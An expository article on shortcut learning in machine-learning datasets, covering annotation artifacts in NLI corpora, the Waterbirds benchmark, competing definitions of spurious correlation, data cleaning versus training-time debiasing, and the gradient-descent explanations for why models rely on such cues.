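# Shortcut learning in datasets: data annotation and training-time debiasing as remedies

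## What shortcut learning is and the two ways to fight it

Shortcut learning occurs when a machine-learning model answers correctly on familiar data by relying on a feature that merely accompanies the right answer. The model then fails on data where the feature and the answer no longer occur together. A classifier that recognizes cows by the grass around them does well on pictures of farms and badly on a cow standing on a beach. In a medical case, a model that seemed to detect pneumonia in X-ray scans had learned to identify the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan, and to predict pneumonia from how common it was there. It did much worse on scans from new hospitals. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) collected such cases and gave the problem its present name. Earlier work used other names for it, including dataset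 bias and the Clever Hans effect, named after a horse that seemed to understand spoken questions but was reading the faces of the people asking.

Ordinary training does nothing to prevent this. Someone collects $n$ examples, each an input $x_i$ with a label $y_i$, and an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters $\theta$ to make the average loss (a number measuring how wrong the predictions are) as small as possible:

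$$\hat{\theta} = \arg\min_{\theta} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta; (x_i, y_i))$$

This procedure is called empirical risk minimization (ERM). The formula scores only whether the model's answers are right, not how it reaches them. The training examples come from the training distribution, which determines which inputs appear, how often, and with which labels. Practitioners usually hold back a random part of the same collection as a test set, so the test set has the same distribution and the same accidental regularities. If the model is used under different conditions, as with the new hospitals, the test distribution that matters is the one found there.

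In a toy problem, Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network could therefore classify the pictures by at least three rules, using shape, location, or the number of white pixels, since the moons are smaller. All three rules would also work on new pictures with the same layout. The network learned the location rule, and its accuracy fell to chance when the shapes appeared elsewhere.

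Shape is the core feature here because the task's designers want to test it and it still predicts the label when conditions change. Location is a spurious cue because it predicts the label in the training data but is irrelevant to the task. A shortcut is a decision rule that relies on a spurious cue, works on the training distribution and fails outside it. A dataset can contain a spurious cue that a given model ignores. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) also distinguishes a correlation in the data from a model's use of it, although researchers disagree about which correlations to call "spurious".

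Nothing in the star and moon pictures shows that shape is the intended rule, and Geirhos and colleagues conclude that no network could infer it from the pictures alone. A person who understands the task, extra data, or an assumption built into the method has to supply the information from outside the labelled examples. Remedies differ largely in which of these sources they use.

### Natural language inference

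The best-studied cues in text come from natural language inference (NLI), the task of judging how a first sentence, the premise, relates to a second, the hypothesis. The label is *entailment* if the hypothesis must be true given the premise, *contradiction* if it cannot be true, and *neutral* if it could be true or false.

Bowman, Angeli and colleagues released SNLI, the Stanford corpus for this task, in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (2015). It has 570,152 sentence pairs. Nearly all the premises were existing photo captions, and about 2,500 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, wrote the hypotheses. A worker saw a caption without its photo and wrote three new captions, one definitely true, one possibly true and one definitely false. In the instructions' example, the original caption was "Two dogs are running through a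 field", and the new ones were "There are animals outdoors", "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" and "The pets are sitting on a couch", in that order.

The labels are good. Bowman and colleagues had four more workers judge about a tenth of the pairs, and at least three of the five labels agreed in 98% of them. The weakness was in the wording of the hypotheses, which often hinted at the label. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone. The correct label depends on the premise, so the classifier should have done no better than always guessing the most common label, which scores about 34.3%. It scored 67.0%. On MultiNLI, a later dataset that crowdworkers wrote in the same way from more varied texts, it scored between 52% and 54%, compared with about 35% for guessing.

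Workers tended to generalize when writing a true sentence, for example by replacing "dog" with "animal". They added an adjective or a purpose when writing a sentence that might be true, which also made neutral hypotheses longer. For a false sentence, they used a negation or said that the people in the photo were sleeping. Some of these habits plausibly come from the example in the instructions, whose entailed sentence contains both "animals" and "outdoors". Gururangan and colleagues named the resulting patterns annotation artifacts, which are spurious cues that arise from the way people wrote, selected or labelled the examples.

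A single word can be such a cue. Serrano, Dodge and Smith (2023), in *Stubborn Lexical Bias in Data and Models*, found that among SNLI training pairs with "nobody" in either sentence, 2,368 were labelled contradiction and 13 had another label. A model that answers "contradiction" whenever the word appears will be wrong on about one in 180 of these pairs. Yet the word does not itself imply contradiction, since "nobody is in the street" follows from a premise about an empty street. All 2,368 contradiction labels could still be correct. As Gururangan and colleagues point out, the problem is the mix of examples, so checking labels one at a time will not reveal it.

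To test whether full NLI models, which see both sentences, use these cues, Gururangan and colleagues divided the SNLI test set into pairs that the hypothesis-only classifier got right and pairs it got wrong. The best of three models scored 93.4% on the first group and 72.7% on the second. The gap is consistent with reliance on artifacts, though pairs without giveaway words may also be harder for reasons unrelated to artifacts.

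These scores are out of date as a measure of what models can do, but the artifacts have outlasted the models. *Mitigating Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Datasets* (2019), one of several later attempts to deal with them, cites a finding by Poliak and colleagues that hypothesis-only models beat the majority guess on six of ten NLI datasets.

In *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026), a small modern model reaches 89.3% on SNLI, and a version that sees only the hypothesis reaches 57.7%. A hypothesis-only classifier reached 67.0% on the same corpus in 2018, so such a score is best read as a lower bound on how much the hypotheses reveal about the labels, because it measures only what one classifier picked up. Data written by language models contains artifacts too. In *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited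 Natural Language Inference*, Proebsting and Poliak (2024) gave three language models the SNLI instructions. Hypothesis-only classifiers scored 86% to 96% on the resulting data, compared with 72% on the human-written original.

A hypothesis-only classifier cannot detect cues that depend on the relation between the premise and the hypothesis. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, targeted such cues with a test set called HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems). They suspected that models follow three rules, each a special case of the one before, and counted how many MultiNLI training pairs support and contradict each rule.

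| Rule: the premise entails... | A pair where the rule fails | Pairs for | Pairs against |
|---|---|---|---|
| any hypothesis built from its words | The doctor was paid by the actor. / The doctor paid the actor. | 2,158 | 261 |
| any unbroken stretch of its words | The doctor near the actor danced. / The actor danced. | 1,274 | 72 |
| any complete phrase in its grammar | If the artist slept, the actor ran. / The artist slept. | 1,004 | 58 |

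HANS has 30,000 sentence pairs generated from templates. The rule gives the right answer for half of them and the wrong answer for the rest. Four models with good MultiNLI scores were nearly perfect on the first half but mostly scored below 10% on the second, where random guessing would give 50%. BERT, a pretrained language model and the strongest of the four, got 0% on pairs that swap subject and object, such as "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge".

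*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) repeated the exercise with ordinary training. BERT scored 52.4% on HANS as a whole, and RoBERTa, a related model with stronger pretraining, scored 74.5%. A model that always answers "entailment" would score 50%, so BERT had learned almost nothing of what HANS tests, while RoBERTa had learned a fair amount from the same training pairs. Both models are small by 2026 standards. The same experiments also include a cue that did not become a shortcut. MultiNLI pairs with "always" or "every" in the premise and "never" or "no" in the hypothesis have about ten times the usual odds of one label, but neither model depended on this pattern.

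### Waterbirds

The standard image example is Waterbirds, a dataset built to contain a known cue. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) made it by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. In the training set, 95% of waterbirds appear on water backgrounds and 95% of landbirds on land backgrounds, so the background is a spurious cue and the bird itself is the core feature.

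A label and a value of the cue together define a group, and the note saying which value of the cue an example has is its group label. Waterbirds has four groups, with the sizes that *ExMap* (2024) lists:

| Group | Training images | Test images |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 2,255 |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 2,255 |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 642 |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 642 |

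Worst-group accuracy is a model's lowest accuracy on any group. Under ERM, Sagawa and colleagues found an average accuracy of 97.3% and a worst-group accuracy of 60.0%. The average is so high because they weighted each group by its share of the training set. With those weights, a classifier that ignored the bird and looked only at the background would score 95% on average and 0% on two of the groups. Training accuracy did not reveal the problem either. The model classified every training image correctly, including all 56 waterbirds on land, but misclassified many new images of waterbirds on land.

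Newer results are better, but worst-group accuracy is still well below overall accuracy. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (Roder and Schweighofer, 2026) reports 93.6% overall and 74.9% on the worst group for ERM with the same type of network. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) reports worst-group accuracies of 72.6% and 70.3% after ordinary fine-tuning of CLIP and SigLIP2, two models pretrained on images with captions. Papers differ in how they average over groups, so worst-group figures are safer to compare.

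Waterbirds is convenient because its makers chose the cue and know the group of every image. A hospital with a folder of X-rays would have to work out both the cue and the groups.

### The two remedies and what each needs

One remedy is data cleaning, which means changing the dataset to try to remove a spurious cue, whether by rewriting, filtering, adding, masking or balancing examples. An editor might write entailed hypotheses that contain "nobody", or paste waterbirds onto forests until the background no longer predicts the type of bird. The model is then trained on the new data in the ordinary way.

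The other way is training-time debiasing, which leaves the examples as they are and changes the loss, the weight of each example, the training procedure or the model. For instance, Sagawa and colleagues replaced the average loss with the loss on the worst group, a method called group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO). Combined with strong regularization, which keeps a model from fitting its training data perfectly, group DRO raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds to 84.6%.

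Cleaning depends on four conditions:

1. Somebody has to notice the cue. A word count exposes "nobody", but a hypothesis-only test would never have exposed the overlap rules behind HANS. Serrano and colleagues suspect that a vast number of cues remain undetected.
2. The cue has to be removable. A background comes away from a bird if someone has the bird's outline. Sentence length is more awkward, because every sentence has one, and an editor can only even it out across labels.
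3. The real signal has to survive. A dog really is an animal, and Gururangan and colleagues warn that throwing out the easy SNLI pairs may also throw out the examples from which a model could learn such facts.
4. No other cue may take the old one's place. If an editor deletes every contradiction containing "no", the word survives mostly in neutral and entailed pairs, where it becomes a new giveaway.

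Serrano and colleagues encountered the fourth difficulty on a large scale. They weighted training examples to make thousands of single words less informative about the label. This method falls between the two remedies because it targets the data's statistics through the loss. The links between single words and labels weakened, but those between word pairs and labels grew stronger, and models trained on the reweighted data still showed clear signs of the old bias.

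Training-time debiasing avoids some of this work because nobody has to edit the data, but it still needs a way to tell the spurious cue from the core feature. Group DRO uses group labels on every training example, so somebody must already have noticed the cue and recorded it. Other methods replace the group labels with a guess, for example that the cue is misleading in the examples an ordinary model gets wrong.

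Either way, the training set usually has to contain examples in which the cue and the core feature point to different labels. Roder and Schweighofer tested this by deleting the 240 Waterbirds training images with a mismatched background. Every remaining bird appeared on its matching background, so reweighting the examples could not separate the two features. Worst-group accuracy under group DRO fell from 82.2% to 27.6%. For a method that retrains only the network's last layer on balanced groups, it fell from 90.7% to 15.1%, below plain ERM's 33.4%. Their own method pastes birds onto other backgrounds, using a detector trained on 287 images with hand-marked bird regions. In the same test, its worst-group accuracy was 13.1 percentage points higher than that of the next-best method, which also had the birds' outlines.

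## Which correlations count as spurious

In statistics, the standard definition of a spurious correlation is one in which neither variable causes the other, so that it comes from chance or from a third variable that affects both. Machine-learning researchers seldom use this definition. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, sorted 287 papers by what they meant by "spurious" and found a causal definition in only 12. Papers more often called a correlation spurious because it fails on new data (44%), because the feature is irrelevant to the task (36%), because relying on it does harm (28%), or because a person would not use it (18%). Some papers fell into several of these categories.

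Whether a correlation is causal doesn't settle whether it is useful. Bell and Wang point out that the tide and the brightness of the night both follow the moon. Neither causes the other, but a model could predict the tide fairly well from the brightness.

The rival definitions are easiest to compare on the same cases. Six of these cases come up repeatedly below: the words "cat" and "not" as signs of contradiction in NLI, "amazing" as a sign of a positive film review, the question "who is the president of the U.S.?", a chest drain on an X-ray of a collapsed lung, and the background of an animal photo.

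### Three definitions from language research

In *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022) found three definitions of spurious correlation in use in language research. A correlation may count as spurious because it has no apparent reason, because it does not hold in new contexts, or simply because it links a single word to a label.

The word "cat" is the usual example of a spurious correlation. It is common in SNLI contradictions, probably because so many of the original photos showed dogs, as Gururangan and colleagues suggest. In *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification*, Wang and Culotta (2020) told annotators to label a word genuine if, all else being equal, they would expect it to help determine the label. By this rule, "enjoyable" is genuine in a film review, and "Spielberg" is spurious even though his films tend to get good reviews.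 Two annotators agreed on 96% of the words, without correcting for chance, and disagreed mainly over slang and abbreviations.

People can apply the rule to words about sentiment and abuse, but it works less well for "not" in NLI. Schwartz and Stanovsky call the definition somewhat subjective, since one could also regard "not" as a genuine sign of contradiction. They add that even a word that genuinely signals sentiment, like "amazing", will mislead a model when the review is sarcastic.

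Asking whether a correlation holds in new contexts seems more objective, because the answer can be checked. The correlation between "not" and contradiction fails this test, since *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) reports that negation goes with contradiction in crowdsourced data but not in text written under more natural conditions. The president question also fails, because its answer changes with context. Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022) gave "Joe Biden" as the sensible answer when there is no other context, but the answer is Donald Trump for 2019 and Josiah Bartlet for the first season of *The West Wing*.

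It is hard to say which new contexts matter, and Bell and Wang found that papers rarely specify them. No correlation holds in every conceivable context, so without a specified target, every correlation would count as spurious. A classifier may work on photos from another city but fail on photos from another continent. Some correlations are unwanted even though they hold widely. Online abuse targets minority groups, so the names of those groups correlate with toxicity in many collections of posts, and a filter that learns this correlation will flag harmless posts containing "gay" or "lesbian".

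The third definition is the strictest. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, describe each input as a list of yes-or-no features $x_i$, such as whether a given word appears. A competency problem is a task in which no such feature, taken alone, says anything about the label:

$$p(y \mid x_i) = \frac{1}{|Y|} \quad \text{for every feature } i \text{ and label } y$$

Here $|Y|$ is the number of labels, so the probability is 1/2 when classifying reviews as favourable or unfavourable and 1/3 for NLI. Gardner and colleagues hold that language understanding should be a problem of this kind, because meaning comes from how words combine. A competent reader does not judge a review by the word "amazing" alone, knowing that it can appear in a scathing one. On this view, the link between "amazing" and praise is as spurious as the link between "cat" and contradiction.

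A program can apply this definition by counting words, but somebody must first decide what counts as a feature, and Gardner and colleagues admit that the choice is somewhat arbitrary. Whether the feature is a word or a phrase can change the result. Serrano and colleagues found 13 SNLI pairs with "nobody" that were not contradictions, whereas *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) reports that the phrase "nobody is" occurs only with contradiction.

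Gardner and colleagues also make an exception. In a grammar task, the model must decide whether a phrase belongs to the verb or the noun before it, as in "We ate spaghetti with forks". After "have", a phrase beginning with "of" nearly always belongs to the noun. Under the formula this correlation would be an artifact, but they do not call it one, because English grammar allows almost nothing else.

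### Causal definitions

*Informativeness and Invariance* (Eisenstein, 2022) compares the competency view with a causal one, using short reviews such as "the pizza was amazing". A word is informative if knowing it alone changes the odds of the label, and in a competency problem no word is informative. The label is counterfactually invariant to a word if replacing that word, with everything else fixed, never changes the label. Replacing "pizza" with "movie" leaves the review favourable, but replacing "amazing" with "greasy" does not.

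Suppose that reviewers write only about pizza and sushi, and tend to like pizza and dislike sushi. A number $\alpha$ between −1 and 1 sets how strong the tendency is:

$$P(\text{pizza}, +) = P(\text{sushi}, -) = \frac{1+\alpha}{4}, \qquad P(\text{pizza}, -) = P(\text{sushi}, +) = \frac{1-\alpha}{4}$$

Therefore, $P(+ \mid \text{pizza}) = (1+\alpha)/2$. With $\alpha = 0.6$, 80% of the pizza reviews are favourable, although the food reviewed never determines the label. This correlation is spurious in the classical sense, and a dataset builder can remove it by collecting reviews until $\alpha$ is 0.

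The adjective behaves differently. Let $\beta_+$ be the share of favourable reviews with plain wording ("was delicious"), the rest being negated ("wasn't disappointing"). Let $\beta_-$ be the share of unfavourable reviews with plain wording ("was disappointing" rather than "wasn't delicious"). Then

$$P(+ \mid \text{positive adjective}) = \frac{\beta_+}{\beta_+ + (1-\beta_-)}$$

If 90% of both kinds are plain, the probability is 0.9. "Delicious" predicts praise here only because people seldom negate adjectives. The adjective becomes uninformative when $\beta_+ = 1 - \beta_-$, and the negation when $\beta_+ = \beta_-$. Both conditions hold only if half of all reviews are negated, which is unlikely in a natural sample of English. Even then, replacing the adjective reverses the label, so a word can affect the label without being informative. A word such as "pizza" can also be informative without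 affecting the label.

Eisenstein recommends concentrating on words that are informative but do not affect the label. This rules out "amazing" as a spurious feature, but it also rules out "not", because deleting a negation changes the label just as replacing an adjective does. Neither criterion gives a reason to treat the negation as spurious and the adjective as legitimate. More oddly, Eisenstein's criterion also rules out "cat". If the premise is about a running dog and the hypothesis is "A cat is running", replacing "cat" with "dog" makes the hypothesis true. The label of such a pair depends on that word, and the accident is how often workers chose cats. Eisenstein concludes that spuriousness cannot be meaningfully defined without domain knowledge, for instance that the names of the actors should not affect whether a film review is favourable.

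Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, replaced the yes-or-no test with two probabilities. Write $Y^{\text{with}}$ for the label an example would have with the feature in it, $Y^{\text{without}}$ for its label with something else in the feature's place, and $c$ for the rest of the example. The probability of necessity (PN) is the chance that the label would change if the feature were different:

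$$\text{PN} = P\big(Y^{\text{without}} \neq y \mid \text{feature present},\ Y = y,\ c\big)$$

The probability of sufficiency (PS) is the chance that adding the feature to an example with another label would produce the label $y$:

$$\text{PS} = P\big(Y^{\text{with}} = y \mid \text{feature absent},\ Y \neq y,\ c\big)$$

Joshi and colleagues average the probability of necessity (PN) and the probability of sufficiency (PS) over contexts, and define spuriousness as $1 - PS$. They concede that this makes nearly every feature in language somewhat spurious, since context can modify anything. It is more useful to separate spurious features by their PN. "Spielberg" and "not" both have low PS, but "Spielberg" also has low PN, which makes it irrelevant, while "not" has high PN. Given the premise that a sum compounds over time, nobody can label the hypothesis "The differential will ___ grow" without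 knowing whether the blank holds "not", but adding "not" to a sentence does not reliably produce a contradiction. *Probing the Probes* (2025) uses the term differently, calling a feature spurious when it is predictive but not causally necessary, which would exclude "not".

A remedy should make a model ignore irrelevant cues completely, but not cues like word overlap or "not". Joshi and colleagues planted an irrelevant cue in MultiNLI by adding "!!" to hypotheses, mostly neutral ones, and compared it with word overlap, which is necessary but not sufficient for entailment. They balanced the labels so that neither cue predicted them, then split the examples by cue, trained a model on one group and tested it on the other. With "!!", accuracy was nearly the same on both groups. But a model trained on high-overlap pairs did poorly on low-overlap ones, especially entailments. The two groups require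 different knowledge, such as that "whole week" means "entire week" or that northern Canada is cold. Erasing overlap from the model's internal representation also reduced accuracy sharply, whereas erasing "!!" did little harm.

It also complicates measurement, because a test for a necessary cue has to keep the cue and change its surroundings, which introduces new difficulties. RoBERTa-large, a larger version of the model in the earlier HANS comparison, correctly classified 56.2% of the non-entailed HANS pairs but 93.6% of the high-overlap, non-entailed pairs from MultiNLI. Part of the failure on HANS may therefore come from constructions that are rare in the training data, such as passives, rather than from reliance on overlap.

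### The same cue under different uses

The common treatment for a collapsed lung (pneumothorax) is a chest drain, a tube that lets air out of the chest. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) had a radiologist review the errors of a model trained on a large public set of chest X-rays. Many of the collapsed lungs the model missed had no drain, though 80% of the cases in the test set had one. The model's AUC, the probability that it ranks a random diseased scan above a random healthy one, was 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for those without, which are untreated and can be fatal.

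The drain is spurious by the invariance test, because painting the tube out of the picture would not change the diagnosis. The visible edge of a collapsed lung is also an effect of the disease, but radiologists look for it, so a rule that counted every non-cause as spurious would be too broad. *Current validation practice undermines surgical AI development* (2025) provides a more precise checklist, which clinicians use to flag variables that are implausible as causes but may occur with the outcome because of workflow. The drain fits this description because a doctor inserted it before the scan.

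Still, a drain does help predict disease. In *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, Kina and Petersen (2026) describe the shortcut as a result of ordinary training fitting each group to its own rate of disease, which is high among patients with drains and low among the rest. When they adjusted a trained model's scores as if both groups had the same rate, AUC rose from 0.23 to 0.73 on scans where drain and disease did not match, and fell from 0.995 to 0.73 on scans where they did. The test sets were small, but the fall gives an idea of how much the drain helps prediction where the old rates still hold. A hospital counting past cases in its archive might reasonably want that information, while an emergency department looking for untreated patients should not rely on it.

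Whether an animal's background counts as spurious also depends on the task. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* defines a correlation as spurious, however strong it is, if it links the label to a feature that was not first specified as relevant to the task. Waterbirds do live near water, so their correlation with water backgrounds exists outside the dataset too, but it is spurious if the task is to classify birds. If the task were to classify habitats, the background would be the relevant feature and the bird the spurious one. Sometimes the list of labels determines which features are relevant. Bell and Wang discuss an ImageNet photo labeled "tench", a kind of fish, that shows an angler posing with the catch. ImageNet has no label for "angler" or "person", so only the fish counts as relevant.

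Applied to the six cases, the definitions give these verdicts:

| Cue and label | No reason in the task | Fails in new contexts | Any single word | Informative, but changing it leaves the label alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "cat", contradiction | Spurious | Probably spurious | Spurious | Depends on the premise |
| "not", contradiction | Disputed | Spurious | Spurious | Not spurious |
| "amazing", praise | Not spurious | Spurious where sarcasm or negation is common | Spurious | Not spurious |
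| "president", "Joe Biden" | Not spurious | Spurious | Spurious | Not spurious |
| Chest drain, collapsed lung | Spurious for finding untreated cases | Spurious among untreated patients | Does not apply | Spurious |
| Background, animal | Spurious for naming the animal | Spurious | Does not apply | Spurious |

### Default knowledge

Under the single-word definition, an annotator would have to balance the data to remove the correlations involving both "amazing" and the president. Schwartz and Stanovsky think this is a mistake. Text states only a small part of the information it conveys (12%, by an estimate they cite), and readers fill in the rest with whatever is most likely. For example, readers assume that people are happy to receive a gift and that an elephant is taller than a zebra. These assumptions have exceptions, but a reader without such assumptions would understand very little, and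 a model could not learn them from data that lacked these correlations.

They accept that defaults have limits. Defaults can mislead, as when people assume Istanbul is the capital of Turkey because it is the biggest city. They make an exception for social stereotypes, where the aim is for the model to have no default at all. They also think it is often better for a model to abstain or ask. They gave a sentiment model the sentence "To my great surprise, the movie turned out different than what I thought", which could be praise or complaint, and the model called it positive with 99.99% confidence. One sentence is weak evidence, but it illustrates the danger of applying a default with near certainty. Defaults also go out of date, as the default that Joe Biden is the US president did in January 2025.

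Gardner and colleagues had already given a partial reply. They write that using the word "amazing" helps if the goal is to sort film reviews, but that a test of whether a machine understands how language expresses sentiment must control for the word because it can mislead. In Eisenstein's toy reviews, for example, a model that uses only the adjective scores 90% when 90% of reviews contain no negation, but 50% when half the reviews in each class are negated.

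The two positions conflict less than they seem to. Schwartz and Stanovsky object to balancing training sets and would like larger test sets. Gardner and colleagues firmly apply their standard to evaluation data but say only that training data should "presumably" meet it too. A model could therefore learn its defaults from ordinary text and then be tested on data where they do not help. The positions still differ on training data, and whether to balance it depends on whether the model will be used where its defaults hold.

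An annotator asked to remove spurious cues also needs to know what the model is for, which conditions may change, and whether the answer should ignore a cue altogether or use it together with its context. Training-time debiasing requires the same decision, expressed either through group labels or through an assumption that replaces them. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) automates much of the process by looking for suspect features in the changes that fine-tuning makes to a model's weights, without labels for the cue. In practice, a person with domain knowledge still has to inspect the features it finds and judge whether they are worth removing.

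## Why models take the shortcut when the real feature is available

Sometimes a spurious cue improves predictions on the training set. In Colored MNIST, models must tell handwritten digits 0 to 4 from digits 5 to 9, but a quarter of the labels are deliberately wrong, so a digit's shape predicts its label only about 75% of the time. The colour matches the label in 80% to 90% of the training images, so a method that minimizes training error will use the colour. In *Gradient Starvation* (Pezeshki et al., 2020), a model trained with empirical risk minimization (ERM) had an accuracy of 23.7% on test images with mostly reversed colours.

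Models' reliance on the background in Waterbirds needs another explanation, because the bird alone determines the label and a model could ignore the background and still reach zero training loss. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, and Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, studied this easier kind of task. Many different models fit such data perfectly, but gradient descent, the usual training algorithm, reaches some of them more often than others.

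### An example with one cue

Let the label $y$ be +1 or −1, and let each input consist of two numbers, $(a\,y,\; b\,y)$. The first is the core feature, with size $a$, and the second is the cue, with size $b$. Both have the same sign as the label throughout the training set, so either alone is enough for perfect training accuracy. A linear model with weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ computes the score $w_1 a y + w_2 b y$ and predicts its sign. Multiplying the score by the label gives the margin, $m = a w_1 + b w_2$, which is positive when the prediction is right and grows with the model's confidence.

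The logistic loss, a standard loss for classification, is $\log(1 + e^{-m})$. Gradient descent changes the weights in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. With a learning rate $\eta$, which sets the size of the steps, each step is

$$\Delta (w_1, w_2) = \eta \, \frac{1}{1+e^{m}} \, (a, b)$$

Every step points in the direction $(a, b)$, so if the weights start at zero, they stay proportional to $(a, b)$ throughout training. They keep growing because the loss never quite reaches zero.

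This is also the max-margin direction, the one that gives every training example a margin of at least 1 with the smallest possible weights. Gradient descent on the logistic loss tends to this direction whenever a linear model can separate the classes. Suppose that $a = 1$ and $b = 2$. Each of the following models has a margin of exactly 1 on all the training data:

| Features used | Weights | Length of the weight vector | Margin if the cue flips |
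|---|---|---|---|
| Core feature only | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| Cue only | (0, 0.5) | 0.5 | −1 |
| Both | (0.2, 0.4) | 0.45 | −0.6 |

Gradient descent tends towards the mixture, which has the shortest weight vector. On an input with a flipped cue, $(a\,y, -b\,y)$, the mixture's margin is proportional to $a^2 - b^2$. Here that is $1 - 4 = -3$, so the model gets the example wrong. With the sizes swapped, it would get the example right. Only the sizes matter, because nothing in the training data distinguishes the core feature from the cue.

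### Why a few counterexamples may not help

Waterbirds does contain such information in its few training images with a mismatched background. In the two-number example, one counterexample of each class would be enough in principle. The weights would then have to satisfy both $a w_1 + b w_2 \geq 1$ and $a w_1 - b w_2 \geq 1$, and the smallest such weights are $(1/a, 0)$. Nagarajan and colleagues point out that the max-margin model then gives the cue zero weight, however rare the counterexamples are.

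However, gradient descent approaches this solution very slowly. If the cue agrees with the label in a fraction $p$ of the examples, the first step changes the core weight in proportion to $a$ and the cue weight in proportion to $(2p-1)\,b$. Later steps correct this, but the gradients shrink as the loss falls. Nagarajan and colleagues proved that the ratio of the cue's contribution to the core feature's falls only as $1/\ln t$, where $t$ is the training time. Halving the ratio therefore means squaring the training time, for example from a thousand steps to a million. The ratio falls more slowly when the cue is more strongly correlated with the label.

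They also isolated this effect in neural networks. They gave one copy of each image a cue that agreed with the label and another copy a cue that disagreed. Then they duplicated the agreeing copies until there were ten for every disagreeing copy. This added no new images, but networks trained on the enlarged dataset relied more on the cue.

Real inputs also contain much irrelevant detail, which gives a model another way to fit the counterexamples to the shortcut. Puli and colleagues trained a linear model on 1,000 examples with 300 features: a core feature that always matched the label, a cue ten times as large that matched it 90% of the time, and 298 features of random noise. The model classified every training example correctly. On new examples, it was right about 90% of the time when the cue agreed with the label and about 30% when it did not.

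The model had used the cue for most of the training examples and memorized the rest, the counterexamples, from their noise. Multiplying each counterexample's noise by the sign of its label and adding the results gives weights that raise the counterexamples' margins in proportion to the number of noise features, $d$. The same weights change the margins of other examples by an amount that grows only like $\sqrt{d}$. With enough noise features, the model can therefore classify the counterexamples correctly without misclassifying the other examples. Puli and colleagues proved that the max-margin model relies more on the cue than on the core feature if the counterexamples make up less than a tenth of the data, the cue is large enough, and there are enough noise features relative to the number of counterexamples. This can happen even when the model has fewer parameters than training examples, as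 in their experiment.

ERM's perfect training accuracy and poor worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fit this pattern. Nagarajan and colleagues give a related explanation for real images. They found that a linear model needs larger weights to separate more digit images. Using the shortcut for most images and learning a small correction for the rest takes smaller weights than using the real feature for all of them.

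If the preference for large margins causes models to rely on the cue, removing that preference should reduce the reliance. Puli and colleagues tested four losses that discourage very large margins, and worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 70.8% under ERM to between 75.9% and 80.5%. The gain supports the explanation, but the remaining errors suggest it is incomplete.

### Simple features first

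In the linear examples, the core feature is as easy to compute as the cue, but a bird's shape is much harder to compute than the colour of the water behind it. Networks tend to learn simple features before complex ones, which is known as simplicity bias. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) defines a feature's simplicity by how many straight pieces a decision boundary needs to classify with that feature alone.

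In one experiment, each image combined a handwritten 0 or 1 with a photo of a car or truck, and the digit and the photo always indicated the same label. Four standard image networks relied entirely on the digit. Replacing the photos at random left their outputs essentially unchanged, while replacing the digits at random reduced their accuracy to chance. Yet one of the same networks distinguished the cars from the trucks with 95.4% accuracy when trained on that task alone.

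The bias can even lower ordinary test accuracy. In another experiment, Shah and colleagues combined a simple feature that predicted the label 95% of the time with several complex features that always predicted it. The networks used only the simple feature and scored about 95% on new data. Without the simple feature, they learned the complex ones and scored 100%. These datasets are artificial, and it is a hypothesis that spurious cues in real data are usually the simpler features. The hypothesis is plausible for text, where a single word can predict the label. *Position* (2026), a review of how networks learn over time, cites evidence that language models learn early in training which word tends to follow which.

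Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, distinguish how well a feature predicts the label from how easily a model can extract it, which they call availability. They drew images of a circle and a square in which each shape's colour indicated the label. When the circle was larger, a standard image network relied on it too much, even if the square was the better predictor. Backgrounds usually cover more pixels than the objects in front of them, so availability may explain part of the problem with Waterbirds.

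In a related test with numerical inputs, the bias was nearly absent in linear models, appeared with one nonlinear layer and grew with depth. A linear model does favour the larger feature in the two-number example, and the results probably differ because the classes in Hermann and colleagues' data overlap. With overlapping classes, a linear model has a single best set of weights, and enlarging a feature only shrinks its weight.

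### Gradient starvation

Simplicity bias explains which feature the network learns first but, as Puli and colleagues object, it does not explain why the network fails to learn the better feature later. Part of the reason is the factor $1/(1+e^{m})$ in the gradient step above. At a margin of 0, the factor is 0.5. Once the cue has raised the margin to 5, the factor is 0.0067, about 75 times smaller, so the example contributes almost nothing to learning the core feature even though the feature is still present.

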